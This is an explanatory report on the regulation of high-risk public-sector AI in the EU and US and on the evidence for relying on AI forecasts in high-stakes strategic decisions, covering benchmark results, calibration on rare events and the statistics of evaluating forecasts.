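The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes as high-risk most AI that helps decide who receives public benefits and some AI that estimates a person's risk of reoffending. Developers must test such systems, keep monitoring them in use and state their accuracy in the instructions. Most of these duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027.

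Lawmakers said they made the change because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The change took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide.

For systems already in use by then, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change a system's design before that. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data, as Rotterdam did every year, would count as such a change.

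Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment is more cosmetic than real and only gives the EU more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Welfare claimants have the opposite reason to object to the delay, because a city could run a fraud model for years before it had to meet the Act's requirements.

The European Parliament and Council gave agencies a clearer right to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to test their systems for bias, under strict safeguards. This should make tests like Amsterdam's easier for agencies to run, though it gives outsiders no access. Lawmakers also removed the European Commission's power to impose a single template for monitoring plans, and instead asked it to issue guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. Developers can therefore choose their own measures, which will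 make systems' records harder to compare.

The Act also sets up a public EU database of high-risk systems, which may supply some of what the Dutch register lacks. Entries will generally include a system's instructions for use, which state its accuracy, but entries for systems used by police will not. The accuracy figures will come from the developer's own tests, and in Amsterdam's case those looked much better than the pilot.

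The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) gives US federal agencies binding instructions on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Its list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes predicting reoffending and detecting benefit fraud.

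Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and write an assessment that compares its expected benefit with that of the existing process. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review that assessment. The agency must then monitor the system and offer people a human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that could not meet these requirements by 3 April 2026 had to stop using the system.

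The deadline had some effect. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs provided the required information for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew four others. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. Both were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so the new label may well be right. The Department of Justice, which runs the federal prisons and PATTERN, had not published an update.

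The memo's main weakness is probably that agencies decide for themselves which uses are high-impact. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would seriously impede critical operations. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver, and few agencies had used waivers by April.

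The memo does not cover state governments or AI in national security systems. Like the EU's law, it also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Neither would therefore cover a scheme like Robodebt or most of MiDAS, Michigan's system for accusing people of unemployment fraud, even though fixed rules did more documented harm than any prediction in this record.

### Does checking help fraudsters or cost too much?

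In the SyRI case, the Dutch state argued that people who knew the indicators could change their behaviour to avoid them. This worry is reasonable for some inputs, since a claimant who learned that several past addresses raised the score might leave some out. It doesn't apply to inputs such as age, which nobody can change.

The risk of helping fraudsters is a much weaker argument for hiding results. A fraudster who knows that 18% of a model's flags are correct, or that it wrongly flags more women than men, still doesn't know how to avoid being flagged. Publishing how much fraud a model misses might tempt some people to cheat, but the DWP already publishes a yearly estimate of fraud and error, and the share of benefits it overpaid has fallen since the pandemic. Other causes explain most of that fall, so it shows only that publishing the estimate did not prevent it.

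None of these cases includes evidence that disclosure reduced detection, although an agency might not notice such a reduction. If an input needs to stay secret, the agency can show an auditor the full model and publish the error rates.

The objection about cost is stronger for small agencies, because a complete set of impact assessments would cost a small town about as much as a large city. But the most informative check, comparing the model's selections with random ones, can cost less than those assessments. Rotterdam was already reviewing about 1,000 people a year. Suppose it had picked 500 of them at random, and that 12% of random reviews and 18% of model-selected ones found an irregularity. The city would have found about 30 fewer irregularities that year than if the model had selected everyone. Even if each were worth €6,600, the figure implied by the city's own savings estimate, the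 test would have cost at most about €200,000. It would have had about a 75% chance of confirming that the model beat random selection after one year, and more than a 90% chance after two.

The Australian government had legal advice about income averaging before Robodebt began. It later had to refund the A$751 million it had collected and pay another A$112 million in compensation under the 2021 settlement.

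## How far does this record support using AI forecasts in high-stakes strategy?

Every check so far relied on large numbers of outcomes, such as hospital admissions, convictions or reviewed welfare claims. Decisions about war or a financial crisis offer few outcomes to check against. By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast ordinary news events about as well as professional forecasters, but there is little evidence of how well they forecast rare, grave ones. This record supports using AI as a second opinion, but not acting on its forecasts alone when a decision is hard to reverse.

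### What makes a forecast strategic

A strategic forecast gives the probability of an event that could threaten a country's security or economy, such as a war, the escalation of a conflict, a financial crisis, a pandemic or a rival's technological breakthrough.

Strategic crises seldom repeat. A flu hub scores forecasts for about 50 US states every week, while a foreign ministry may face one serious invasion scare in several years. Results also come slowly. Nobody can fully score a five-year forecast of a rival's missile programme until the five years are over, and by then the AI system that made it will be obsolete.

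A strategic forecast, like a pandemic projection, can change the outcome it predicts, because an opponent who hears a public warning may put off an attack. An opponent who knows which signals a model uses can also send false ones, for example by calling a troop build-up an exercise.

People may then disagree about whether the event happened. Researchers at Uppsala University count a conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year as an armed conflict and one with at least 1,000 as a war, so a border clash that kills 30 soldiers could meet the first definition but not the second. If a rival keeps its technology secret, forecasters may never learn whether their forecasts about it were right.

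### How many forecasts it takes to catch a bad one

Suppose a system gives each of many events a 5% chance, but 10% of them happen. This error could lead a minister who would pay for a precaution at any risk above 7% to wrongly go without it.

An evaluator can count how many of the events happen and work out how likely that many would be if 5% were right. This is a one-sided exact binomial test. Suppose the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of condemning a sound forecaster and wants an 80% chance of catching the bad one, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of forecasts *n* and the cut-off *c* must then satisfy

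$$P(X \ge c \mid n,\ 0.05) \le 0.05 \quad \text{and} \quad P(X \ge c \mid n,\ 0.10) \ge 0.80$$

where *X* is the number of events that happen. The smallest *n* that works is 169, with a cut-off of 14 events. On average a sound forecaster would see about 8 events and the bad one about 17.

| Stated probability | True rate | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 27 |
| 5% | 10% | 169 |
| 1% | 2% | About 900 |

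A ministry that recorded ten 5% forecasts a year would need 17 years to reach 169. These figures also assume the events are independent, but crises tend to happen together, since one war can raise energy prices and bring down a government elsewhere. If the outcomes within each group of ten forecasts have a correlation of 0.2, the number needed rises by a factor of 2.8 (1 + 9 × 0.2), to about 470.

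Common forecasting scores barely penalize understating the chance of an unlikely disaster. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Saying 5% when the true chance is 10% adds 0.0025 to the average score. Saying 50% when the true chance is 70% adds 0.04, which is 16 times as much. A forecaster could give every disaster half its true probability and still rank near the top of a leaderboard based mostly on ordinary questions.

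### Conflict and intelligence forecasts

The US government has funded conflict forecasting since the 1990s through a panel of academics now called the Political Instability Task Force. Its best-known model, which Jack Goldstone and colleagues published in 2010, used four facts about a country, including its type of government and its infant mortality. It distinguished countries heading for instability from stable ones two years ahead, with over 80% accuracy.

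That accuracy is less useful than it sounds because instability, like welfare fraud, is rare. Suppose that 2% of 160 countries become unstable each year and the model classifies 80% of both the unstable and the stable ones correctly. It would flag about 34 countries, and fewer than three of the flags would be correct. A list that short could help a ministry decide where to send diplomats but could not justify sending troops.

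ViEWS, a project of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. In 2020 it ran a competition to predict how violence in Africa would change over the following six months, and a simple combination of the entries beat the average entry. Conflict forecasts have a track record because they can be scored across many places and months. They do best where fighting has already begun, since violence this month is a good guide to violence next month. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, economists who forecast conflict, call outbreaks in countries without recent violence the "hard problem", and those outbreaks are often the ones that surprise governments.

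Intelligence agencies rarely score their own forecasts. One exception is a 2014 study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, which compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts distinguished well between events that would happen and those that wouldn't, and their probabilities were well calibrated. Their main fault was underconfidence, which was greater on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy. The result is encouraging about trained analysts, but many of the questions were fairly easy, and analysts could do well on average across 1,514 forecasts while showing poor judgement on the few that concern a major war.

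The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* provides another scored record. In 2022 the institute questioned 169 people about threats including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. Some were specialists and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions. The two groups did about equally well on the 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, but 38 questions are too few to settle much. Even if all 38 forecasts had been 5%, the test above would have detected a true rate of 10% only about a third of the time.

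### Language models against expert forecasters

The same institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on questions about events that have not happened yet. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the institute generates the other half automatically from data series, including a database of political violence. For comparison, 39 superforecasters answered one round of questions in July 2024.

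In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several language models. On the market questions it ranked slightly above the superforecasters, the first system to do so. A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, and the same test gave 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values mean the tests did not detect a difference in accuracy, which does not prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters.

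Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the comparison sets improving AI systems against human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the problem in its own caveats. It has to adjust for differences in question difficulty, and it says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Early leads can also disappear. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary ranking in March 2026, but only one did in April, after more questions had resolved.

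Entrants can also see a market price for each market question, and a system that only repeats that price will look skilled. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, calculates what copying would score on the benchmark's 100-point index.

| Forecaster, market questions only | Score |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50.0 |
| Plain language models without the price | 51.5 |
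| Plain language models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price it was shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did beat the price when each was tested on its own, which is fair because other people had already singled them out. But the superforecasters' score comes from only 57 resolved questions.

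The plain models' scores matter to a government because most of its strategic questions have no market price. Those models had no tools, so a system that can search the news should do better. But the 16-point jump between the second and third rows shows how much of the apparent skill came from the crowd's forecasts.

A market price can also be a poor guide. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) compared prices on the betting site Polymarket with CDC's flu ensemble for 16 weekly markets. The ensemble did better on all three scores, and on two of them the best mixture of the two forecasts gave the market no weight. In the first week, market prices implied a nearly 8% chance of a total lower than the number already recorded. For monthly measles counts, a standard statistical model did about 34% better than the market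 on the logarithmic score. Weekly trading came to about $15,000 to $25,000, compared with $3.7 billion for the 2024 US presidential election. A market on whether two little-known neighbouring countries will fight is likely to resemble the measles market more than the election market.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a cleaner test, because professionals and AI "bots" answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap that chance easily explains (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. On a yes-or-no question the score is

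$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bots' probability for what happened}}{\text{professionals' probability for what happened}}\right)$$

If the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60% probability, a gap of 20 points means that the bots gave it about 49%, and a gap of 0.26 points means that they gave it 59.8%. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

These results come from specialised systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that, on Metaculus's chart, ordinary AI models were approaching the site's crowd by May 2026 but were still far below the professionals. An official who asks a standard chatbot for a forecast should not expect the accuracy of the winning bots.

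The questions also come from ordinary news. The spring round described in Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, included questions on how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Other live tests cover even shorter periods. In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a system that ranked first for three weeks in a row on FutureX, a ranking of forecasts for the coming week, and also tested it on events due the next day.

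### What is known about rare events

Language models can be well calibrated on average. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which covers 1,367 events, found that the stronger models' probabilities were typically within five percentage points of the observed rates, and that every model tested was better calibrated than the market. But while an average error of five points is small for a forecast of 50%, an error of that size on a forecast of 5% means the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

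Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used simulated worlds in *ForecastBench-Sim* to get enough rare events. They ran a version of the game SimCity up to a certain year, described the city to 24 language models and asked how likely various events were, including disasters. They then ran the simulation forward 1,000 times from the same point, so they knew the true probabilities almost exactly. On 940 questions the true chance was 5% or less, averaging 1.5%.

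Every model overestimated these chances. The models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, and none was more accurate than a constant forecast of 5%. A strategy game in which five civilisations trade and fight is closer to international politics. In that game, the average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%, while the true figure was 2%.

Part of this overestimate arises because the researchers selected events that the replays had shown to be unlikely, which no forecaster could have known. Suppose half of a set of disasters have a 1% chance and half have a 19% chance, and forecasters can't tell from the descriptions which are which. The best forecast for all of them is 10%, but on the 1% half alone it looks ten times too high. The constant 5% forecast also benefited unfairly from hindsight, because the researchers chose it knowing the range. A fairer baseline, the average rate for similar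 questions in other worlds, beat 8 of the 24 models in the city simulator and 15 in the strategy game.

The models also answered without tools and, where the researchers could control it, with as little reasoning as possible. More capable models overestimated less in the city simulator, so newer ones may do better. The study is good evidence that small probabilities from a language model need checking, but it doesn't prove that a specialised system would be wrong by the same amount.

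Sudden reversals in growth also cause problems for AI forecasts. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) showed models the rising phase of 50 simulated epidemics and asked them to forecast ranges up to 210 steps ahead. More capable models did worse because they extended the top of the range along the growth curve, but the epidemics peaked and fell. When growth was linear before the same kind of crash, more capable models did better. More capable models also did worse on real data for COVID-19, US house prices and hyperinflation, but not for flu.

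A Claude Opus 4.6 forecast of Brazilian prices in the 1980s included the possibility that a currency reform would end the inflation. Its central estimates still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high. When Merrill and colleagues converted forecasts like these into yes-or-no answers, the more capable models looked better again, so the usual benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

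The later simulation study, by several of the same researchers, did not find this pattern in its strategy game, where more capable models gave better ranges at every forecast distance. The ranges were still wrong, but in the opposite direction. At 150 turns ahead they were too low, with the outcome above the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time instead of 25%. The direction of the error seems to depend on whether growth continues or breaks, which is what a strategist most wants to know.

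### The case for relying on AI forecasts

The most practical advantage of AI forecasts is speed. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. A ministry could use such a system to watch a hundred countries in more depth than any human team could.

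An AI system can answer hundreds of small questions a month, so it can build up a scored record much faster than a human panel. This helps with the shortage of outcomes to score forecasts against, but it doesn't make the forecasts accurate. The cost is also hard to check. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 12 benchmark papers in which none of the eight papers on AI agents reported what running them cost.

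AI systems have also won live tests in forecasting hurricane tracks and epidemics, and de Neufville reports that in August 2026 they held five of the top ten places, including first, in a Metaculus contest open to everyone. But these wins came on short-range questions, and storms and viruses do not react to forecasts as an adversary can.

Another argument for using AI forecasts is that ministers already act on forecasts from advisers whose accuracy nobody has measured, and who often say "likely" or "a real possibility" without giving a number. An AI system whose forecasts have been scored, even with modest results, may deserve more trust than an adviser whose forecasts have not. The Canadian study weakens this argument by showing that an agency can score its analysts' forecasts too. Until a government does so, it cannot know whether the AI forecasts better than its own staff.

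### The case against, and how well it holds

Tests on past events can make AI forecasts look much better than they are. Xu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. One is the use of later data, which inflated the results of Google's COVID-19 test. The other occurs when the language model's training text already includes the outcome. A model asked in 2026 to "forecast" the invasion of Ukraine has been trained on text reporting that it happened. According to *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), telling a model to ignore the outcome does not reliably make it reason without that information. This is a good reason to ignore most impressive results on past wars, but the problem does not affect ForecastBench or Metaculus, which use events that have not yet happened, or freshly generated simulations.

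Shared errors are a harder problem because different companies' models learn from much the same text. In the simulated city, all 24 models overestimated rare events, so their average would be too high as well. A government that consulted five models that agreed might treat this as five separate confirmations. Two rival governments using similar models could also misread a crisis in the same way. Human experts share sources and assumptions too, but they can differ in what they know first-hand. The best remedy is probably to combine AI forecasts with judgments that people reached without AI, although none of these studies tested that on strategic questions.

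Evidence of how well people forecast rare events is just as lacking. Nobody has 169 comparable forecasts of major war from any adviser, human or machine, and governments still have to decide. Officials therefore can't justify preferring human judgement on such questions by saying it has proved itself, but this doesn't show that an AI's 5% is right. Nobody can verify the difference between 5% and 10% in either case, so a decision that depends on it is based on a guess.

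The simulated models erred on the side of caution, but caution can also do harm. If a government mobilises its army because a system forecasts a 20% probability when the true figure is 2%, a neighbouring country may mobilise in response.

### When an official could reasonably rely on one

The system should have a live, scored record on similar questions, meaning the same kind of event over a comparable time horizon, with opponents who can react. A good record of forecasting next week's news is weak evidence that a system can forecast a war within three years. If the main event is too rare to build a record on, a ministry can break the question into nearer-term ones, such as whether a rival will call up reservists by June or evacuate its embassy. Fifteen such questions a month would produce 180 outcomes in a year, although some would depend on each other. This tests how well the system forecasts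 earlier developments, but not whether it can forecast the final step from preparation to attack.

Its forecasts should also beat a baseline chosen beforehand. For an outbreak of war, the baseline could be how often pairs of hostile neighbours have gone to war in the past. For an existing conflict, it could be a forecast of no change from last month. If a market price exists, the system should beat that too, and evaluators should check whether enough money is at stake for the price to be informative.

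Officials should write down their own probability before they see the AI's, because even superforecasters lean on numbers they have already seen. Dominus quotes one who explained a ForecastBench answer by saying the market price of 36% was "about right". Recording the human forecast first keeps it independent and lets the ministry later compare the accuracy of the two. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from Bright Line Watch, a group of academics who monitor American democracy, allows some of this comparison by publishing probabilities from experts, the Metaculus crowd and three AI systems side by side, with the AI systems' reasons. However, the forecasts have different dates, so later ones may reflect more news.

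Each forecast needs a number, a deadline and a rule for deciding whether the event happened, including who decides if the facts are disputed. A forecast of "a growing risk of conflict" can never be proved wrong. The ministry should also record which version of the system made the forecast.

Finally, officials should plan for the forecast being wrong. Before acting, they can ask whether they would make the same choice if the true probability were a fifth or five times the stated one. If the AI says 5%, that means a range of 1% to 25%. Checking that embassy staff can leave quickly is right across the whole range if it is worth doing at any probability above 0.5%. A pre-emptive strike is wrong across the range if it is justified only above 60%. If the threshold for an action falls within the range, the forecast alone can't settle the matter, and officials should look for more information or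 choose steps they can undo.

The plan should cover the AI system as well as the decision. A ministry could agree to suspend the system if at least four of the first 27 events it gives a 5% chance happen. If the events were independent, a well-calibrated system would reach that threshold about 4% of the time.
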